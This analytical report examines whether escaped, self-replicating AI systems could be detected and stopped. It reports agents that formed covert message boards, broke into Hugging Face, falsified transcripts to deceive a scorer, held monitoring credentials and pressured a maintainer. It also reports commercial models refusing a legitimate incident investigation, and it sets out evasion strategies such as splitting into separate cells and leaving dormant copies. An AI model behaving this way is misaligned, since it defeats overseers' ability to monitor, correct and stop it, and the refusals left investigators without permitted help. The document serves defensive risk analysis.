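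Uuk and colleagues argue that responsible researchers may never be able to get realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities. Someone would have to release a replicator to find out whether it can survive on the open internet. So none of these tests shows an AI sustaining itself for weeks among real hosts, banks and defenders. They do show that the technical steps of copying are no longer much of a barrier for the best models. The remaining practical problem is getting enough money to keep running.

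### Earning, buying and stealing

An escaped AI that tried to earn money through legitimate work would compete with its own developer, which sells the same kind of work, buys chips in bulk and has customers who trust it. Falling prices for inference, the running of a trained model, reduce what an escaped copy can charge as well as what it pays to run. This weakens the usual argument that falling prices are making survival easier.

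EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price customers paid for large AI models, weighted by use, fell 39% between October and November 2026. Chip rents rose over the same period. If a copy had earned $1,100 a day from ordinary AI work in October, and its prices fell with the market, the same work would have earned $671 a day in November, well short of its rent. Rents may not have stayed high, though. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden glut of AI computing power.

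Fraud might pay better, but cheated customers complain, banks freeze accounts, and cloud hosts cancel servers when they discover that the payment card was stolen. A human fraudster can wait until people stop looking, but a copy on rented chips owes another $44 every hour. It could store its weights cheaply and start again later, but it would earn nothing in the meantime and would need someone or something to restart it.

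Identity checks are also less of an obstacle than they might seem. Hetzscholdt's assessment lists them and the difficulty of staying deployed for long as the two main barriers to replication. The UK AI Security Institute agrees about deployment, but it lists obtaining compute and money among the things models do best, at least in simplified tests. Real banks are presumably harder to satisfy, but a person could open an account for an AI, knowingly or not, and some ways of holding money don't involve a bank.

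Cryptocurrency is the obvious example, since anyone can create a wallet without showing identification, although the exchanges that turn coins into dollars usually ask for it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that being able to acquire cryptocurrency is almost the same as being able to acquire resources, because it is so easy to swap for goods and services. Many agents now handle money in their normal work. The UK institute classified more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services, and found that a growing share of the tools released between December 2024 and July 2025 let the AI carry out transactions rather than just read data. An agent that escaped from such a job might already have access to funds, although the owner could cut off any account still in the owner's name.

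An AI that steals compute doesn't have to pay rent or set up most of the accounts, but it has to keep control of machines whose owners may notice that they are slow, hot or expensive to run. Models did worst at this kind of upkeep in RepliBench. Model size matters even more here than it does for rented chips. A small model can run on any of a great many machines, but a trillion-parameter model needs sixteen linked AI chips, which are valuable enough that somebody is usually watching them closely. A small population may also struggle to grow, since in the mathematical model in *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), agents that hack together multiply only above a critical number.

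The escaped AI most likely to survive in the near future is a small one on stolen or very cheap hardware, and the most capable models would be the hardest to keep running. That difficulty is a real protection, but it weakens as small models improve. In Air and colleagues' test, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of the runs it attempted, while the older Qwen3.5-122B, more than four times its size, succeeded in 19%. The larger model needs two H100s, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour, or $120 to $192 a day. The smaller one costs about a quarter as much to run, or less.

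### Why open weights can't be recalled

A small model's weights are also likely to be public already. A company can withdraw a closed model by switching it off, because customers reach it only through the company's servers. When a company publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them gets a complete, working copy. The company can then delete its own page, ask other sites to do the same, and change the licence. But the downloaded copies will still run, even without an internet connection, and nobody keeps a full list of who has them.

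A fault found after release is therefore permanent, unlike a fault in a closed model. The developer can publish a corrected version, but users can keep the old one. Safety training is of limited help because anyone with the weights can remove it with a little further training. Air and colleagues also found that they could often get round the Qwen models' refusals just by describing the task differently.

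Public weights also make an escaped system easier to maintain. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent worked out that its model was available on Hugging Face and downloaded a fresh copy from there instead of copying the weights from its own server. Nobody had suggested this. An agent built on an open model can therefore lose every copy of its weights and still replace them, as long as its software and instructions survive somewhere. Taking the model off the main hosting sites would make this less convenient, but somebody else could upload it again.

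In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months, depending on the measure. The gap may be smaller for replication. In Air and colleagues' May 2026 paper, the open model Qwen3.6-27B matched the 33% success rate of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released that March, though Opus 4.6 was still far ahead of both.

This lag limits what a closed developer can achieve by guarding its weights. Suppose the first model able to support itself outside its developer's hardware is closed. Good security might keep it from ever getting out, but if the lag held, an open model with similar abilities would be free to download within a year. People could then set such a system running loose, deliberately or through carelessness, without any model having to escape.

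The months in between still have some value, because defenders know what is coming and can prepare. The UK institute calls such a gap an "adaptation buffer". Defenders could use the stronger closed models to find and fix the flaws that a replicator would exploit, and banks and cloud companies could tighten their checks. When the open model arrived, defenders would probably have closed models several months ahead of it. That lead helps most on machines that someone maintains, and much less on devices that no longer receive updates, such as an old television box.

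## How quickly would an escape be noticed and stopped?

Operators can't start regaining control of an AI until they know they need to. The detection delay is the time an AI spends doing something forbidden before anyone notices. People then have to work out what is happening, decide what to do and do it. The published timelines of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face are among the few detailed enough to measure each of these steps.

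The agents responsible were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI can find and exploit security flaws. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, but it could fetch software from an internal package server. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

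### From the first note to the last checkpoint

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that was missing a file left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. Others found the note and left their own, and the server became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and agents that were online when they should not have been, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

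On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents had gained administrator rights over the package server the day before, and on 4 July their traffic overwhelmed it.

Responders investigating the crash on 5 July found an unauthorised account and other signs of a takeover. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route they knew about. A rebuilt server went online early on 6 July without the old messages. The leaders handling the incident didn't yet know how much the message board mattered, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

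Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The intrusion began the next morning, and in under 13 hours the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked servers). They eventually ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

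Hugging Face locked the attackers out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, still not knowing which model was behind it. The next day OpenAI, worried as a customer, asked whether its data was affected.

At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts on the package server, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in to its systems, and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

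By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, and the company had locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights), which it had missed because it had so little traffic.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answer to any ExploitGym task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers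 without the break-in.

Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

### Where the time went

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first reach the internet, 26 May | OpenAI starts stopping the runs, 19 July | 54 days |
| Alert of 27 June | OpenAI starts stopping the runs | 22 days |
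| Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | Hugging Face locks them out, 13 July | About 2 days |
| Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's servers | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 8 days |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | OpenAI starts stopping the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI starts stopping the runs | OpenAI shuts down the last checkpoint, 29 July | 10 days |

Most of the 54 days passed after people at OpenAI had first noticed something. A team there saw the forbidden internet access at about the time it began, and the on-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June. As at Knight Capital, people had seen enough to act but did not use a working off switch. OpenAI's technical report concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI blog post from the same day,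 says they "should have".

The decision of 27 June is easier to understand because this was a hacking test. Agents in such a test are supposed to probe things, so an alert about probing may have looked like a sign that the test was working. Stopping a large run is also expensive, and a company that stopped one for every odd alert would finish few tests.

The weekend timing can't have helped either. The alert of 27 June, the crash of 4 July and the start of the intrusion on 11 July all fell on Saturdays. The alert of 19 July came on a Sunday, at 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

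Between the alert on 19 July and the first attempt to stop the runs, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and became administrators of a research cluster. OpenAI doesn't report that they interfered with the monitoring, but they held credentials for it for almost three hours while the runs continued. At 17:34, three minutes before the responders began stopping the runs, an agent solved its assigned task.

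OpenAI has since changed its default response to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, they then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Under that rule, uncertainty about an alert like the one on 27 June would have been a reason to stop. OpenAI is also building a system that ends a test if nobody answers the page.

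These times matter most if an AI is copying its own weights. Suppose agents had begun sending out a one-terabyte model at one gigabit a second when the alert sounded on 19 July. The transfer would have taken about 2 hours and 13 minutes, so it would have finished more than three hours before anyone started stopping the runs. An alert at the start of the same transfer under the new rule should bring a pause within an hour, when less than half the file had gone. (A copy that did get away could then begin making more.)

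A terabyte of data leaving a company is easier to spot than short messages hidden in a package server. OpenAI is adding detectors for unusual volumes of outgoing traffic, but an alarm only helps if it reaches someone who is awake and allowed to stop the run.

### Why the clean-up of 5 July failed

The rebuilt package server had been online for just under 47 hours when agents got through it to the internet again. The tests had been paused for much of that time. Among the new agents whose records METR examined, the first started at about 21:00 on 7 July, roughly three hours before the breach. Responders had closed the routes they knew about, but the agents found another, previously unknown flaw in the server, which still needed an internet connection to work.

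OpenAI launched the new agents itself, so this could happen without any agent surviving the clean-up. METR found that the agent that started the main July message board didn't know about earlier ones. It was stuck on an impossible task and noticed other agents using the same server, much like the agent in May.

The clean-up had also left the model unchanged. The research agents that rebuilt the board ran on weights that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the old board and the internet access existed. OpenAI later found that, during that training, agents had sometimes earned rewards after using tools they weren't supposed to use, and serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common.

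On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server. They used it to create a new administrator credential. OpenAI notes that agents who could do this did not need to keep a hidden program running on the server. A responder who searched only for suspicious programs could therefore have declared the machine clean while agents could still regain access.

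The message board similarly outlasted its first users. METR saw signs that later agents found it after 13 July and adopted the system of digital signatures that the earlier agents had invented to prove their identities.

OpenAI's second clean-up was much more thorough. Responders disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. The company started rebuilding the whole compromised cluster, removed the package server from the research environment, and at first blocked all outgoing connections from the sandboxes. It also withdrew the model, which it had not done on 5 July.

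This delayed OpenAI's work. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Even so, OpenAI didn't find the last checkpoint until six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down. OpenAI was searching its own hardware, using its own records, and nobody was hiding anything from it. A search for copies on other people's machines would have none of those advantages.

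### Why the recovery worked

The agents acted on machines all over the internet, but the model that chose their actions ran on OpenAI's hardware. The script they left on Hugging Face's servers only fetched commands and sent back results. When OpenAI stopped the runs, nothing left on other machines could decide what to do next.

That depends on the weights having stayed where they were. OpenAI lists credentials, private data, test files and code among what the agents took, but no model weights, though it does not say outright that no weights left the company. The cluster that the agents took over on 19 July supported the sandboxes, and controlling it would not necessarily have given them the weights. The weights probably never left, based on the published evidence, but this conclusion relies on OpenAI's own investigation. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings, while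 METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the extent of the security breach.

Hugging Face's defence also mattered. The company used AI to sort through its security alerts, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. Its staff then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run themselves, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days. A smaller company without the hardware to run such a model might have been unable to continue.

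Locking the agents out of Hugging Face did not stop them, however. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network. Somebody has to trace an attack to its source before the people who can shut down the AI know they need to. In this case, tracing the attack took a week after the lockout, even though the source was a well-known company already in contact with the victim.

The agents were also unusually easy to catch. They crashed a server with their own traffic, and METR found that whenever they reasoned about falsifying records, they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI also saw little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would presumably have drawn less attention.

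Luck also helped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, while the attack was well under way, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process killed them but doesn't know what it was. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

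### What the records can show

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, while a few refused.

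The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what each agent thought and did. In roughly 7% of them, the agent had falsified some entries, so the transcript showed a different command from the one the computer had run. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test of the technique, but subtler falsification would have been harder to find, and METR can't rule it out.

OpenAI's technical report states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors, but METR found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. These accounts are difficult to reconcile, although the two organisations may mean different records or different attempts. Investigators of the next incident will need to know which records they can trust.

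METR discloses the limits of its review. OpenAI restricted it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first signs in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. The review also did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards and response were. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR writes that, except where marked, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

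METR needed that access because the transcripts were far too long for its three investigators to read. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR saw no sign that they lied but isn't confident it would have noticed. The figures for messages and participants are probably reliable as rough estimates, since the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them. The descriptions of the agents' intentions deserve more caution.

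### A warning or a successful containment?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, focuses on the week in which OpenAI didn't know that its agents had broken into another company, and judges OpenAI's monitoring inadequate. OpenAI delayed the release of Astra, and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These consequences make it seem unlikely that the incident was a stunt to show off a powerful product, which some commentators wondered about incidents of this kind, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

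It could reasonably be called a success. Hugging Face removed the intruders within about two days and found no tampering with the public models it hosts. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The runs ended when people stopped them, and the model is now encrypted and locked away. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, this was probably not a loss of control at all, since regaining control was clearly possible and was costly but not ruinous.

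Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, but not if it implies that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

The incident is better evidence about detection than about recovery. OpenAI stopped agents that weren't trying to avoid being stopped, on hardware it owned, so its success is weak evidence that it could stop copies running elsewhere. The delays are more worrying, because OpenAI could observe these agents far better than anyone could observe a copy on a rented server abroad. OpenAI still took 54 days from the first unauthorised internet access to notice the problem, and the agents' attack on its own systems was what alerted it.

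Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

### What METR expected in March

METR had examined the risk of such an event a few months earlier, in its *Frontier Risk Report*. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR used this information, its own tests and published research to assess whether the companies' AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to begin a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

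It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They did not have the means to make one robust enough to withstand serious security and monitoring measures. METR expected the robustness they could plausibly achieve to rise substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The arrangement gave the companies considerable protection. Any of them could withdraw without METR announcing it, and they could black out non-public information about themselves. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. However, METR did not need their approval to publish, though it sometimes had in the past.

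The events in July fit the first half of that conclusion well. OpenAI had authorised the test runs, but not the message board or anything the agents organised there. The second half is still largely untested. The agents' activity went on for 54 days mostly because nobody tried to end it. After the one partial attempt, on 5 July, OpenAI started new agents in much the same conditions. Nothing suggests that the agents could have prevented OpenAI from stopping them once it tried.

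### A faster response in London

A second incident began at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) days after OpenAI's announcement. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes agents taking "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine hacking test. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), dates the activity to 25 to 28 July and reports that the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, harmed nobody.

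The institute had run the test 122 times and found 19 such actions in ten of the runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. On 28 July, staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving their systems. According to Cyber Daily, they opened an investigation within an hour and ended the tests they were running.

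The detection delay was therefore at most about three days, compared with eight for OpenAI after the intrusion at Hugging Face began. The institute had an easier job because it was monitoring 122 runs rather than tens of thousands of agents, and OpenAI's announcement a week earlier may have made the institute's staff more alert. But the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access without specifying what they must not do there, so external traffic was not in itself a sign of trouble.

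The institute's technical paper lists five factors that may have contributed to the agents' behaviour, according to Pinsent Masons. One was that the institute, like OpenAI, had switched off some safeguards to test the models' full capabilities.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Both incidents were discovered through their side effects, which were odd account activity at OpenAI and odd data transfers at AISI. A more direct method is to have another AI read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and flag anything alarming. OpenAI already did this for many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not for the hacking tests. OpenAI says the monitor it now uses would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

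That estimate is probably too optimistic. OpenAI had used this incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour, an advantage the monitor won't have in the next incident. An extra day's notice would also have achieved little under the old rules, when staff could look at an alert and let the run continue. Still, the agents wrote openly in their reasoning that they were attacking a third party and meant to deceive the scorer, and METR found that they showed no interest in disguising those thoughts.

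Operators may not be able to rely on such frankness for long. In the spring, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how people oversee AI systems and how that oversight could weaken. Such oversight includes auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents.

Monitoring may already be getting harder. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is better than its predecessors at avoiding monitoring. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models of that class use tools, so it is relying more on a method that may be getting weaker.

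If written reasoning becomes less informative, the obvious substitute is records of actions, but the agents in July had learned to falsify those records.

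## Why does recovery get harder as the system gains time and capability?

An escaped system may copy itself for as long as nobody notices it, so responders who start late have more copies to find. Suppose each copy starts new ones at an average rate r, and responders shut copies down at an average rate d. A population that begins with N(0) copies then has, after a time t,

N(t) = N(0)e^((r − d)t)

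copies, where e is about 2.718. It shrinks only if d is greater than r.

For example, ten copies that double every week become 20 after one week and 2,560 after eight. If nobody removes any, r is about 0.69 a week. To reverse the growth, responders would have to remove copies fast enough that the average copy lasted less than about ten days.

In Air and colleagues' tests, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. They contrast this with the median of ten days that companies took to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. A real replicator would be slower because it would have to find its own targets. But detection after ten days would be too slow to stop the growth of even a population that would otherwise double weekly. If half the copies disappeared within ten days of starting, the population would still double about every 23 days.

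The formula also overstates the responders' chances, because it assumes that they remove a fixed share of the copies however many there are. A human team can handle only so many cases. If it can remove 50 copies a week and the population doubles weekly, it could eliminate a population of fewer than about 72 copies, but a larger one would keep growing. Left alone, ten copies would pass 72 in about 20 days, and after that the same team would fall further behind every week.

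Even a removal rate above r may not be enough if new escapes keep happening. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that lets a coding agent copy itself to divide up large tasks. A few copies start successors outside the authorised environment, and monitoring removes these successors so quickly that each leaves fewer than one of its own on average. Every unauthorised family therefore dies out, but the expected number of unauthorised copies can still grow without limit if the authorised population keeps growing and producing new ones. OpenAI's clean-up on 5 July failed for a related reason. The company removed the agents' access and then launched new agents itself.

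Cadotte also constructs a case in which a population would die out under either of two fixed sets of rules, but doubles every generation when the rules alternate. Something similar might happen if responders blocked stolen servers one week and rented ones the next, while the AI's copies moved to whichever kind was open. This is a mathematical possibility, and nobody has observed it in AI agents.

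### Finding every copy

If even one copy of an escaped AI survives, the AI can use it to rebuild its numbers. If responders find each copy independently with probability q, they find all n copies with probability q^n. When q is 0.99, that probability is about 82% for 20 copies. For 2,560 copies it is about one in 150 billion, and on average 26 would survive. If those 26 doubled weekly, there would be 2,560 again in under seven weeks. For responders to have an 82% chance of finding all 2,560 copies, their chance of missing each one could be no more than about one in 12,700.

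Three sweeps in quick succession would solve the problem if each had the same 99% chance of finding any remaining copy. But later sweeps would probably have a lower chance, because the copies that survive the first would tend to be the hardest to find. Cadotte compares this to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant strains to seed later infections. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly predicts that copies that evade detection or earn money more efficiently will replace the others.

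This kind of selection requires copies to differ in ways that they pass on to their successors. Copies with identical weights can still differ in their instructions, notes and hosting. For example, if a sweep of cloud companies misses the copies on private hardware, those copies may well put their successors there too. Cadotte thinks it is uncertain when AI agents will start to evolve this way without human direction.

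The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that responders find each copy independently. If all 2,560 copies share one identifying feature, such as a payment account, responders who have a 99% chance of finding that feature have the same chance of finding every copy. If the copies fall into 20 groups, each with its own supplier, the chance of finding them all is 82%. The number of groups therefore matters more than the number of copies. In July there was in effect only one group, because every agent depended on OpenAI's hardware.

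Air and colleagues list several signs that copies might share, including large file transfers, unusual chip use and network scanning. But their agents moved the 119-gigabyte model in four different ways and set up each copy differently, and ordinary AI companies also transfer large models. The weights are another obvious thing to search for, but for a popular open model, the search would also match many innocent users' files.

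A system that understood this arithmetic could split itself into cells with separate hosts, accounts and methods. The cells would then lose some of the benefit of working together, which could be considerable. In the mathematical model in *Ecology of AI Agents*, agents pool their discoveries, so a larger group is more likely to succeed in breaking into new machines. The critical population, above which additions outpace losses, is

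N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref) / (1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

Here p_ref is the success rate of a tested group of N_ref agents, p_crit is the success rate needed to replace losses, and β measures how much each increase in numbers helps. In the paper's illustration, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, they need 20%, and β is 0.035, which gives a critical population of about 463. If 463 agents split into ten cells that shared nothing, each cell would be far below the threshold and would shrink. Responders could also defeat such a population by reducing it below 463, without finding every copy.

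Small changes in the assumptions change this threshold a lot. If the group of 16 succeeded 15% of the time, the threshold would fall to about 90. If losses were a quarter higher instead, the threshold would rise to about 2,900. Nobody has measured β for this task. According to the paper, OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published tests of agent groups on security tasks have used at most 16 agents.

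### What capability adds

A more capable system can increase r and reduce d and q in several ways, some of which have much better evidence than others.

Current models already conceal misbehaviour. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, METR's spring report describes models that often seem to know they are breaking instructions and try to hide it from users. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts when the task was hard enough. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when testers told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often slipped past a monitor that saw only their actions. These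 findings mainly concern detection inside a developer's own systems. An escaped copy would be hiding from cloud hosts and banks, which never see a model's reasoning and have to judge it by its traffic and payments.

The evidence is strongest for hacking. Air and colleagues measured a rise in replication rates, and AISI found that recent open models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. An escaped system can use hacking to gain new machines and access to the responders' own tools, as when the July agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring sensors.

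How far this will go can only be forecast. In September, Anthropic's chief executive worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly aligned as July's could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Income would let a system add copies faster, keep idle copies as backups, and pay people to help it, but for now this is mostly a projection.

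Persuasion could help an escaped system even if it had no technical advantage. It wouldn't need to convince anyone for long. If its population doubled weekly, each week its opponents spent arguing would give it time to double again. AISI has published large experiments in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people. But a security chief deciding whether to close an account has more reason to resist than people in an experiment do.

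The institute's own incident in July is more relevant evidence. In its later analysis, the institute reported that Mythos 5, a current Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept.

Some models also prepare for shutdown, though not always well. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gave agents a service to keep running and then threatened to terminate it. One agent created a separate backup of the service instead of adding copies to the threatened one. Others kept adding copies as the available space shrank, or made backup after backup without checking whether the first had worked. In an earlier experiment that Air and colleagues recount, Claude 3 Opus exfiltrated its weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful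 requests, compared with 0.5% of control trials.

The countermeasures that would cause responders the most trouble are still hypothetical. Gruetzemacher describes a system that splits its weights among household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When people start restoring the networks, the program reassembles the system, which then has information about why its first attempt failed. He concedes that this might take too much computation and time. But a dormant copy would produce none of the traffic or payments that usually lead to discovery, so its d would be close to zero.

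An escaped system might also improve itself. Amodei says that AI has advanced much faster since about this summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. That is happening inside companies with enormous amounts of compute. A copy on sixteen rented chips could not train a frontier model, but it could improve its supporting software. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which a simple set of tools enabled a 32-billion-parameter model to copy itself in 70% of runs when it already had access to the target. An escaped system could also wait for someone to publish a better open model, then move its notes and instructions to that model.

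All these abilities matter less if the system can't keep a plan going. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that agents could not operate alone for as long as loss of control would require, because they lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to surprises. It also noted that the length of task they could manage had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. By May, Air and colleagues were citing a doubling time of roughly four months. Agents would then manage tasks about three times longer after a year at the slower pace, or eight times longer at the faster one, so the February judgment may stop being true.

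### Entrenchment

Responders may find a system and still be unable to remove it because too much depends on it. Entrenchment is how deeply a system is embedded in infrastructure and institutions, and therefore how much removing it would damage them. An AI can become entrenched without ever escaping or resisting anyone.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to pay for labour. If AI takes over the work, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people lose the influence that came from being needed, such as the ability to strike.

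Reliance on AI could weaken both people's ability to intervene and their willingness to do so. Firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the ability to do it, even before the AI is good enough. A port that had scheduled its ships with AI for ten years might no longer employ anyone who could do the job by hand. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose out to companies that don't. The winners can then use their wealth to influence the politicians who might restrain them. A state that depended on taxes from AI profits would have a further reason to keep the AI systems running.

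The warning signs might look like good news, since the economy could grow quickly throughout. In the paper's simplified projection, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

The mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe could operate, but their own figure for labour's share suggests that it had not yet had much effect. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. A financial crash or a shortage of chips could interrupt that progress and force people to relearn some of what they had delegated. Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that delegation doesn't by itself mean lost control, because people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system.

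The argument about skill seems stronger than the one about will. People lose skills they don't practise, whatever their politics, and staff who have forgotten how to run a port can't relearn it during an emergency. A government's willingness to act, however, could change overnight if an AI did something frightening.

### The self-exfiltration window

Gruetzemacher combines capability and entrenchment in a matrix for AI systems that work against human control:

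| | Little entrenched | Deeply entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| **More capable** | Self-exfiltration window: the system has just become independent and still relies on compute and networks that people can identify | Rogue AI: the system resists control, prepares for countermeasures and may own money or physical assets |
| **Less capable** | Nuisance rogue: the system resists shutdown and could do significant harm, but is not seriously difficult to contain | Replicating swarm: many simple agents on cloud servers and household devices, hard to eradicate because they are everywhere |

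The matrix puts two different difficulties on one axis, finding an AI and removing it safely. A swarm on old television boxes is hard to find, but removing it would affect few people. An AI that runs a power grid is easy to find but dangerous to remove. Responders would need better detection for the swarm and a way to run the grid manually.

The window is the most useful part of the scheme because it identifies when a highly capable system is still vulnerable. Gruetzemacher calls it narrow without saying how long it lasts. Its length would depend largely on how the system obtained a second place to run. At the prices used earlier, a copy of a trillion-parameter model that rented its chips and took in $2,000 a day could afford a second copy after about eight days. A copy that stole its hardware might need only an hour after finding a suitable server to break into. OpenAI's monitoring took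 eight days to raise the decisive alert after the intrusion at Hugging Face began, and AISI took about three days to notice its own incident. With delays like those, responders might just catch a copy that rented its chips but would probably miss one that stole its hardware.

Some systems may try to escape before they are ready. Gruetzemacher suggests that an AI expecting a newer model to replace it soon might take significant risks. Responders would then face a less prepared system than they feared, and a failed attempt would alert everyone else.

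### What the defenders gain

Growth makes a system harder to eradicate but also harder to conceal. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance each week of doing something that exposes the whole operation. Twenty copies would have about an 82% chance of getting through a week unnoticed, while 2,560 copies would have almost none. Having many copies helps a system survive once people begin to hunt it, so a system that stays small to avoid notice gives up that protection.

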